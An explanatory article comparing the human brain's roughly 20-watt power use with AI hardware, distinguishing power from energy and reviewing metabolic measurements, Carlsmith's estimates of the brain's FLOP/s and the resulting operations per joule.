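# Energy efficiency of the human brain compared with AI hardware

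## What is being compared when a 20-watt brain is set against AI?

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a computer monitor. The data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models draw megawatts to gigawatts. Writers on computing often compare these figures to argue that the brain is far more efficient than any machine and that engineers should copy it. Riaz (2026) starts from the brain's 20 watts in this way in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*. Spalding (2026) repeats a popular comparison between a 20-watt brain and a 20-megawatt supercomputer in *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*.

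Both figures are about right, but they measure power, the rate at which energy is used. Efficiency is work done per unit of energy, and a figure in watts gives neither the work done nor the total energy used.

### Power and energy

A watt is a unit of power, the rate of energy use, and equals one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time. Electrical energy is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a 1-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules.

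Suppose a person whose brain draws 20 W takes ten hours to write a report, using 200 Wh. A machine that draws 2,000 W and writes an equally good report in six minutes also uses 200 Wh. The machine draws a hundred times as much power but uses the same energy per report. If it finished in three minutes, it would be more efficient than the brain, even though the ratio of their power would be unchanged.

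The scientific literature also mixes up energy and power. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* contrasts the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, with a brain that uses about 20 watts. The first figure is an energy and the second a power, so comparing them requires choosing a length of time. At 20 watts, a brain would take 50 million hours, or about 5,700 years, to use 1,000 megawatt-hours. How efficient that makes the brain depends on what it would do in that time.

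### Where the 20 watts come from

Physiologists cannot measure the brain's power use directly, so they measure how much fuel it consumes. The brain runs almost entirely on glucose, which it burns with oxygen from the blood. Because it stores very little, the amount it uses is the difference between what the arteries bring in and what the veins carry away.

Kety and Schmidt (1948), in *The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow*, developed a way to measure the brain's blood flow and oxygen use in people who were awake. Volunteers breathed a low concentration of nitrous oxide for ten minutes while the experimenters drew blood from an artery and from the internal jugular vein, which drains the brain. Brain tissue absorbs the gas until it is in balance with the blood leaving it. The faster the blood flows, the sooner the level in the vein reaches the level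 in the artery, so the flow can be calculated from the gap between the two levels over time. In 14 healthy young men, it averaged 54 cubic centimetres per 100 grams of brain per minute. Multiplying the flow by the difference in oxygen content between artery and vein gave an oxygen use of 3.3 cubic centimetres per 100 grams per minute.

BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain* gives a slightly higher average of 3.5 millilitres per 100 grams a minute, or 49 millilitres a minute for a 1,400-gram brain. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain uses about 1,000 joules a minute, or 17 W.

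Measuring glucose instead gives a higher answer. According to BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain*, 100 grams of brain take up 31 micromoles of glucose a minute. Burning all of it completely would give the whole brain a power of 20 W. But in the same data, the brain takes up only about five molecules of oxygen for each molecule of glucose, and complete burning takes six. Some of the glucose must go elsewhere. *Where Is the Oxygen?* recounts that Kety suggested this when he calculated a ratio of 5.54. So 20 W is, if anything, a little high.

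Popular accounts, such as Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain*, tend to reach 20 W by taking the resting body's power as 100 W and assigning a fifth of it to the brain. By the figures in *Synapses*, a resting adult consumes about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute. That is equivalent to closer to 87 W, a fifth of which is again about 17 W. Spalding's article gives 20 watts in its headline, but the figure in its text, about 340 kilocalories a day, works out to about 16 W.

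The lowest figure in circulation, about 12 W, is harder to trace. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives this figure for the brain, which implies oxygen use about two standard deviations below the average that Kety and Schmidt found. However, it almost exactly matches the estimate for the cerebral cortex alone in Herculano-Houzel's *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011), which is 249 kilocalories a day. The 12 W may be a cortex figure mistaken for a whole-brain figure, or a fifth of the power a rather small person uses at rest.

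The brain's power use also varies from person to person. One standard deviation either side of Kety and Schmidt's mean spans about 14 to 18 W for a brain of average weight. "About 20 watts" is best read as "somewhere between 15 and 20". The rounding matters little, because estimates of how much computing the brain does vary far more.

### Hard thought costs almost nothing extra

The brain's power use may not rise when a person concentrates. In *The Effect of Mental Arithmetic on Cerebral Circulation and Metabolism*, Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues (1955) measured the brain's oxygen use in 13 young men, first at rest and then while they solved arithmetic problems read aloud to them. The men's pulse rates rose and the electrical rhythms of their brains changed during the arithmetic, but their brains used the same amount of oxygen as at rest.

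Sokoloff and colleagues left open whether thinking requires no extra energy, busy regions use more while others use less, or the extra was too small for a method that measures the whole brain at once. Later work with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive relative of glucose that gets trapped in the cells that take it up, favours a mixture of the last two. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) review this work in *The metabolic costs of cognition* and put energy use during a demanding task at about 5% above rest, with a rise in the regions at work and a relative fall elsewhere. In *The restless brain*, Raichle (2015) puts the increase at often less than 5%. Even within an active region, the extra energy use is modest. In *Nonoxidative glucose consumption during focal physiologic neural activity*, Fox, Raichle and colleagues (1988) found that glucose uptake rose by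 51% but oxygen use by only 5%, and burning glucose with oxygen yields nearly all the energy.

The energy attributed to a mental task depends on whether the brain's baseline use is included. An hour of chess takes 20 Wh if everything the brain uses is counted, but only 1 Wh if the count is limited to the increase over daydreaming. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, argues for the full amount because a brain cannot stop keeping itself alive and watching its surroundings while it works. That seems right for most purposes.

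Signalling uses only part of the brain's steady 20 W. In grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the connections between neurons, Jamadar and colleagues estimate that signalling uses about 70% of the energy. The rest goes to maintaining the resting voltage across cell membranes and to general housekeeping. In white matter, the insulated long-distance wiring, signalling uses only 18%. Estimates for the whole brain range from about half, in Engl, Jolivet and colleagues' *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (2016), to about four-fifths, in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*.

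Some of this spread arises because people count different uses of energy. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, attributed only 13% of the cortex's energy to nerve impulses and 38% to maintaining resting voltages, without which neurons cannot signal. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, counted only energy in the form of ATP, the molecule that powers processes inside cells, and separated computation from sending signals over a distance. That left 0.2 W for computation in the whole cortex. Comparing a data centre with that figure instead of 20 W makes the ratio a hundred times larger.

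### The vocabulary of the machine side

Computer engineers count work in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on two numbers with decimal points, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, which draws hundreds of watts.

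A neural network is stored as a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers from data, which happens once and uses a great deal of energy. Inference runs the trained model to produce output each time someone uses it. A brain does not separate training from inference, because it keeps learning while it works. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word.

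### Three different comparisons

With work and energy both in hand, there are three ratios that people compute, and they often slide from one to another without notice.

Engineers compare the energy per operation, in joules, that a chip uses for one floating-point operation (FLOP), such as a multiplication, with the energy a brain uses for one synaptic event, the arrival of a nerve impulse at a connection between two neurons. The inverse measure is operations per joule. The weakness of this comparison is that it assumes a synaptic event and a multiplication are the same amount of work.

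Energy per task can be compared by measuring the energy a person and a model each use to do the same job, such as translating a page or fixing a program. This comparison doesn't depend on how many operations either performs, but the two results have to be equally good, and a person's working hours are hard to assign to one job.

The energy of learning is the energy used to acquire an ability, through a training run for an AI model or years of life for a person. The energy for a training run is spent once, and a company can then copy the trained model onto any number of machines, which isn't possible with a brain.

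Olin-Ammentorp made all three comparisons and got different results. Language models on current GPUs used less energy per word than a person in conversation. Most accelerators used more energy per operation than the brain, though the gap was closing. The brain was far more efficient at learning. People who say that the brain is more efficient than AI, or the reverse, are relying on one of these comparisons, usually without saying which.

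Each ratio also depends on its system boundary, meaning what the energy figure includes. A chip needs a server, and the server needs a building with cooling and a power supply. A brain needs a heart, lungs and a gut, which serve roughly the same purpose as the chip's cooling and power equipment.

| Boundary | Energy per operation | Energy per task | Energy of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain alone, about 20 W | 20 joules spread over one second's synaptic events | 20 Wh for an hour's work | 175 kWh for a year |
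| Whole body, about 100 W | Five times as much per event | 100 Wh for an hour's work | 877 kWh for a year |
| Chip alone | Chip's power divided by its operations per second | Chip's power times the time on the task | Power of all the chips times the length of the run |
| Server | Adds the ordinary processors, memory and fans around the chip | Adds the same parts, and time spent waiting for requests | Adds the same parts, and the network that links the chips |
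| Data centre | Adds cooling and losses in the power supply | Adds these too, and spare machines for busy hours | Adds these too, and the storage that holds the data |

Counting the whole body instead of just the brain multiplies every human figure by five. For learning, Olin-Ammentorp uses the body's 100 W, because a child learns by moving about and handling things. No single row is correct, but a comparison should not use the narrowest boundary on one side and the widest on the other, such as a bare brain against an entire data centre.

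### Twenty watts against twenty megawatts

A bigger problem with that comparison than the boundary is that a data centre running a popular model serves many people at once. If a data centre drawing 20 megawatts were answering a million people at the same moment, it would be using 20 W for each of them, and the factor of a million between it and the brain would disappear. Serving many people together also reduces the energy needed for each request. An accelerator spends much of its energy fetching parameters from memory, and by batching, which means processing many requests together, it can fetch them once for the whole group. A brain holds one conversation at a time, so it neither needs batching nor could do it. The advantage of batching disappears when a machine has only one user, as a robot or a home computer might.

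Comparisons with supercomputers are different because most supercomputers don't run chatbots. Jamadar and colleagues compare the brain's 17 W with a computing cluster's roughly 2 megawatts and describe the gap as up to six orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, although the gap between those two figures is about five. The 20-megawatt machine in Spalding's article is Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Scientists use it largely to simulate physical systems with numbers about sixteen digits long, which no brain can do at any power. A person multiplying two sixteen-digit numbers on paper might take ten minutes, which at 20 W is 12,000 joules for one operation. Frontier does about 80 billion operations per joule. Comparing the two on Frontier's own work is as silly as the original comparison, and it makes the brain less efficient by a factor of roughly 10^15.

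The original comparison sounds fair because it comes with a claim that the brain is as fast as Frontier. Spalding quotes Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who credits the brain with the equivalent of an exaflop, or a billion billion operations per second. Frontier's figure comes from timing a standard calculation, while the brain's comes from counting neurons, connections and impulses, then deciding how much arithmetic each impulse represents.

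## How many operations per second does the brain perform?

Nobody has measured how many operations per second the brain performs. Every figure, including Madhavan's exaflop, is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain at a chosen level of detail.

The estimate depends heavily on how detailed a model of the brain is used. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of whole populations of neurons would need 10^15 FLOP/s, while one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10^43. Finer detail does not make an estimate more accurate. For example, Nvidia's V100, an older GPU, has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. An investigator who did not understand the chip and counted one operation per transistor per cycle would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000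 times the roughly 10^14 it actually performs.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the fullest treatment of the subject, uses the V100 to make this point. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted the estimate for its forecasts of when AI would match human abilities.

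### The exact question

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can, given the right software. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and producing working code within an hour. It does not matter how the computer produces the outputs or whether it is conscious. Carlsmith also assumed that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, which real machines often cannot do.

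A FLOP/s figure derived from the brain estimates how much computation should be enough to do the brain's work. This is a weaker claim than saying that the brain performs an equivalent number of operations, since it may not perform anything resembling a FLOP. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might convince a builder that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but it would not show the smallest number that would work, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "has".

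### Counting synaptic events

Carlsmith most trusts the mechanistic method, which starts from the brain's parts. When a neuron fires, a voltage spike travels down its output fibre, the axon, to its synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. The size of the push is the synapse's weight. Carlsmith reasons that other processes inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest.

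The first step is to count synaptic events. A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, and most estimates give each 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15. The average firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. Even these rates may be too high, because electrodes tend to detect the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so seldom that recordings may miss them.

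The brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. From the energy available to the cortex, Lennie calculated an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 using assumptions that all understate the energy a spike needs. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith therefore adopts a range of 0.1 to 1. Multiplying this rate by the number of synapses gives between 10^13 and 10^15 synaptic events per second. Many older estimates used far higher rates. Bostrom assumed 100 spikes per second in 1998, and Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per connection per second in 1999.

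In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. This addition need not be as precise as a standard FLOP, which uses 32-bit numbers. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate.

A real synapse is more complicated than an addition. Its effect rises and fades over milliseconds, and it sometimes fails to release any chemical. Sarpeshkar, who designs electronics modelled on biology, allowed 40 FLOPs for the rise and fade alone. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOPs per event as a high estimate, to cover this complexity and leave some room for anything else that might matter.

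All of these estimates assume that a synapse requires no computation between spikes. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

### Firing and learning

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. This can take about as many operations as modeling the synapses, even though there are thousands of synapses for every neuron. A synapse receives a spike at most about once a second on average, while a simulation may recalculate each neuron's state a thousand times a second or more.

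The amount of computation depends on how the neuron is modeled. A function often used in artificial neural networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, takes one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, or 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real cells, takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or 13,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how charged particles flow through a neuron's membrane, take 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses the Hodgkin–Huxley figure as the high end but expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

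Learning requires further computation, but any estimate of how much is a guess, because no one knows what rule the brain uses to change its synapses. Neuroscientists have proposed simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, and these take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Many of the physical changes in the brain are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, formed and disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith's estimate for learning ranges from less than 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event.

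Brains also send signals in other ways, including through hormone-like molecules called neuropeptides and through glia, the cells that support neurons. Carlsmith adds no operations to his estimate for these signals, because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide. A cell that is not a neuron uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which is evidence against glia doing most of the computing.

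The table shows the calculation three times. The low and high columns use the ends of Carlsmith's ranges. The middle column uses roughly the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, with Izhikevich's model for firing and 10 FLOPs per event for learning.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
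| FLOPs per event for signalling | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Signalling, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |
| Firing, FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 13,000 | 1.2 million |
| Firing, FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons | 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| FLOPs per event for learning | Under 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Learning, FLOP/s | Under 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |
| Total, FLOP/s | 2 to 3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith rounds the range to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s because the inputs are too rough to justify precision to within a factor of three. For signalling, the ten-thousandfold spread comes from a factor of 10 in the number of synapses, 10 in the firing rate and 100 in the FLOPs per event. Better microscopes and electrodes could narrow the first two ranges, but settling the FLOPs per event also requires a theory of what the event does.

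Merkle, Mead, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Tegmark and others have all estimated the brain's operations per second by multiplying synapses by firing rates, with results from about 10^12 to 10^17. Agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because a flaw in the shared method would affect them all.

### Computing inside the dendrites

Many neuroscientists think a neuron does more than add up its inputs and fire if the total is high enough, which is all that the estimate so far includes. A neuron's inputs arrive on dendrites, branching fibres that can generate spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living rats, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body.

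Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. A simple neuron that sums 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and passes the total through a non-linear function that takes 10 FLOPs would use 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs were instead grouped onto ten branches, each summing 100 of them and applying its own non-linear function before the cell body combined the results, the total would rise only to 1,120. A dendritic tree cannot have more branching points of this kind than it has inputs, so even in the extreme case the total rises about elevenfold.

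Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in this argument. The argument compares the extra work with a neuron that processes all its inputs at every time step, but the estimate for synapses counts only the inputs that receive a spike. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, receives an average of one spike per millisecond. If a computer also had to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond, the amount of computation could increase a hundredfold or more.

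The best-known evidence for a high figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (preprint 2019, journal publication 2021). They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a large cell in the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the cell's voltage and when it would fire. A good match required a network seven layers deep, with 128 channels in each layer. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

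Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain with 10^11 neurons would require 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 20,000 times the top of the mechanistic range.

That figure is probably much too high. Multiplying by 10^11 treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, but about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells with comparatively few synapses. Counting only the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex lowers the total to about 3 × 10^20. Beniaguev and colleagues also described their network as an upper limit, since a smaller one might perform equally well.

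A deeper problem is that predicting a system's behaviour can take far more computation than the system itself performs. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested avoiding this problem by testing whether a real cortical neuron can be taught a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out most of what a neuron computes. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

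### Activity that may not be needed

There are also reasons to think the mechanistic range is too high. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to compensate by having many of them carry the same information. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. Because a computer's parts rarely fail, it might represent those ten quantities directly, without simulating thousands of neurons.

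One example is a group of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, mainly by keeping up a rhythm. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit from this group and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce almost the same rhythm. A programmer who wanted only the rhythm might not need to model neurons at all. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological details also help it change smoothly from one mode to another, which most computer models cannot do. Some of the detail that looks wasteful may therefore have a function that no one has tested for.

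The brain also evolved under limits that engineers don't face. It had to be made of slow cells, fit inside a skull and develop from a plan encoded in a small genome, and every intermediate version had to survive. Carlsmith finds the arguments that less than 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would suffice more convincing than the arguments that more is necessary. That seems right for the question as Carlsmith puts it, because one efficient program would prove that a small amount of compute is enough, while no single result could prove that a large amount is required.

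### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. It scales up the amount of computing that job takes to estimate the total for the whole brain, without counting synapses.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many calculations the brain performs by scaling up from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He took the retina's job to be detecting edges and motion. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and he assumed that each one carries a signal about its own patch of the scene ten times a second. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^9 calculations per second for the retina. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy, which Moravec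 rounded to 100,000, giving 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's retina figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, depending on the scaling method. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses.

The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. It adjusts to light levels that vary a billionfold over a day, partly anticipates where a moving object will be, and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the spikes the retina sends to the brain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' model of salamander cells would need about 10^13 FLOP/s if scaled to a full retina, and Batty and colleagues' model of primate cells would need about 10^14. Scaling these estimates to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

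These figures for the retina are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's. The extra functions probably explain only part of the gap. Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the retina's job, while the network builders tried to reproduce its exact output, spike by spike. They also did not look for the smallest network that would work. Carlsmith treats the high figures as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is too low.

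Carlsmith also applies the method to the visual cortex, using EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. The network uses 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling that figure up to the whole brain depends on two unknowns. The first is how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into recognising objects rather than other visual tasks, such as judging distance and guiding movement. The second is how much bigger the network would have to be to match people on unusual images, which such networks still misclassified in 2020.

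If recognition takes 10% of the visual cortex and the network needs to be 10 times bigger, the estimate for the brain is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. If recognition takes 1% of the primary visual cortex and the network needs to be 1,000 times bigger, the estimate is 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith admits he more or less made up these inputs, and he doubts that the share of the cortex even has a true value. The similarity between these results and the mechanistic range therefore provides little support for either estimate.

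### Comparing signal traffic

Computers and brains both spend much of their effort moving data. The communication method estimates how much information the brain moves and infers how much computing would go with it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses a supercomputing measure called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is the number of edges, or links between points, that a machine follows each second as it searches a large random network. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, treated neurons as points and synapses as edges, so each spike arriving at a synapse counts as following one edge. This gave an estimate of 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain, which was higher than the supercomputers of the time, but within a factor of ten.

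To convert the TEPS estimate to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight top supercomputers, which performed roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At that ratio, the brain would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the brain's TEPS figure is just its number of synaptic events per second, so this is the mechanistic method again, with 500 to 600 FLOPs per event. That number reflects how engineers happened to balance computation and communication in supercomputers.

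Christiano made a looser comparison, with the V100. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 moves 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. Since the brain moves less data than the V100 by these estimates, perhaps it also does no more arithmetic, which would put it at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Comparing memory instead gives a much higher estimate, because storing one byte for each synapse would fill roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

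### Carlsmith's verdict and the experts' disagreement

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. The higher figure is based partly on a fourth method, which uses the energy needed to erase information. Carlsmith's median guess for one type of brain-like model is also about 10^15. For comparison, the V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed 10^14 FLOP/s, while Japan's Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10^17.

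The experts disagreed. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought that very simple neuron models, which add up inputs and fire at a threshold, capture what matters. Eric Jonas said that active dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computing as simple addition. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might learn by adjusting its ion channels, the tiny pores in cell membranes, as well as its synapses. There are far more channels than synapses, so learning would then require correspondingly more computing.

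Much of the disagreement is about where the burden of proof lies. Some experts start from a simple model that works fairly well and ask for evidence that it leaves out something important, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can safely be left out. Existing data cannot settle the question because in most of the brain nobody knows what a circuit does, so nobody can check whether a simplified version still does it. As of 2020, no simulation even of the worm *C. elegans* behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations, although the worm has only 302 neurons and its wiring was mapped in 1986.

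Estimates also depend on who is asked. Carlsmith warns that the people interviewed were not a representative sample and probably leaned towards low estimates. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, attendees favoured a level of detail that would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. They were mostly asking what it takes to copy a brain, which is harder than matching its performance.

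### What working language models add

In 2020, Carlsmith could test the estimates only against programs that did small parts of what a brain does, such as labelling photographs. His example tasks were harder: solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a scientific paper within a week, and answering every question in the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. Language models now do work of this kind, and the amount of computation they use is easy to estimate.

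A language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses on each token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second performs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 10^13 FLOP/s. Companies rarely disclose how large their strongest models are, but a model ten times as large would need only 10^14 FLOP/s at the same speed. Reaching 10^15 FLOP/s at that speed would require 10 trillion parameters per token. Very long documents require more operations per token because the model also compares each token with the ones before it.

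So computing power near the bottom of Carlsmith's range seems to be enough for much skilled office work. Fifty tokens a second is more than ten times the pace of speech, although much of a model's output may be intermediate steps that nobody reads.

This doesn't show that 10^13 FLOP/s would be enough for everything. Carlsmith's question covers any cognitive task a brain can perform, and he mentions neurosurgery and calligraphy as possible examples. Those tasks also include learning new skills over months, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed during inference.

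The success of language models does not show that the brain performs only 10^13 operations per second. While a programmer works, their brain also maintains balance, monitors their surroundings and forms memories, and these tasks may account for most of its synaptic events. Alternatively, synaptic events may do less useful arithmetic than the usual count assumes. The models' success is consistent with either explanation.

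## How many operations per joule does the brain achieve?

Operations per joule are operations per second divided by watts. Dividing Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by the brain's 20 watts gives between 5 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^15 FLOPs per joule. At 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough, the result is 5 × 10^13, or 50 trillion.

Carlsmith's figures are amounts of computing that should be enough to match the brain, so these results are best read as targets for engineers. A machine that needed 10^15 FLOP/s to match a person would have to reach 50 trillion FLOPs per joule to do it on 20 W. With better software, it would need fewer operations and could match a person on the same power at a lower efficiency.

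### Counting synaptic events

Olin-Ammentorp counts synaptic events directly, which avoids having to decide how many FLOPs each one equals. At an assumed 0.7 spikes per neuron per second and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the brain produces 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 events per second. On 20 W, that is 3.5 to 35 trillion events per joule, or roughly 0.03 to 0.3 trillionths of a joule per event. Olin-Ammentorp compares these events to the multiplications a chip performs, but concedes that equating the two is reductive.

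The tenfold range reflects only the uncertainty about the number of synapses, because the calculation uses a fixed firing rate of 0.7. A rate of 0.16, the estimate based on the cortex's energy supply, would lower the range to between 0.8 and 8 trillion.

A calculation based on glucose consumption supports the upper part of Olin-Ammentorp's range. Karbowski's *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the glucose that brain tissue consumes by the number of synapses in it. The average in the primate cortex is 5,000 to 9,000 glucose molecules per synapse per second, which release about 2 to 4 × 10^-14 joules when burned. If each synapse receives 0.7 spikes per second, that is about 17 to 30 trillion events per joule. The calculation covers only the cortex and uses the same firing rate, but it doesn't depend on the number of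 synapses in the whole brain.

### Which input matters most

The table below starts from a middle case and changes one input at a time. The middle case has 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per neuron per second, 10 FLOPs per synaptic event and 20 W of power. It gives 4.5 × 10^13 operations per joule, excluding any extra computation for firing and learning.

| Input changed | Values tried | Operations per joule | Spread |
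|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.5 × 10^14 | 10 times |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 to 1 | 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.5 × 10^14 | 10 times |
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 to 100 | 4.5 × 10^12 to 4.5 × 10^14 | 100 times |
| Power of the whole brain | 20 W to 15 W | 4.5 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^13 | 1.3 times |
| Energy counted | All 20 W, or 0.1 W for computation alone | 4.5 × 10^13 to 9 × 10^15 | 200 times |

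The two largest differences between estimates of the brain's operations per joule come from choices about what counts as an operation and which energy to include. The brain's power, which is measured, hardly affects the answer.

Changing one input at a time also hides the fact that power rises with firing rate. Attwell and Laughlin calculated in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) that one extra spike per neuron per second would raise oxygen use in rodents by 145 millilitres per 100 grams of grey matter an hour. Human brain tissue uses about 210 millilitres per 100 grams an hour in total. An estimate that combines a high firing rate with a low power is therefore suspect.

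### Which watts to count

The 0.1 W in the last row comes from Levy and Calvert's *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021). Before publication, they had estimated 0.2 W. They started with the energy in the glucose the brain takes up and subtracted what cells lose as heat when they turn that glucose into ATP. They then estimated how much ATP each process uses. Charged particles cross a cell's membrane when its voltage changes, and the cell's pumps use ATP to push them back.

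Levy and Calvert defined computation as the work a neuron does in combining its inputs to decide whether to fire, and communication as sending the spike along the axon and releasing chemicals at the far end. They estimated that the cortex uses about 0.1 W for computation and 3.5 W for communication.

Dividing by 0.1 W overstates the brain's efficiency, because that figure covers only the cortex while the synapse count covers the whole brain.

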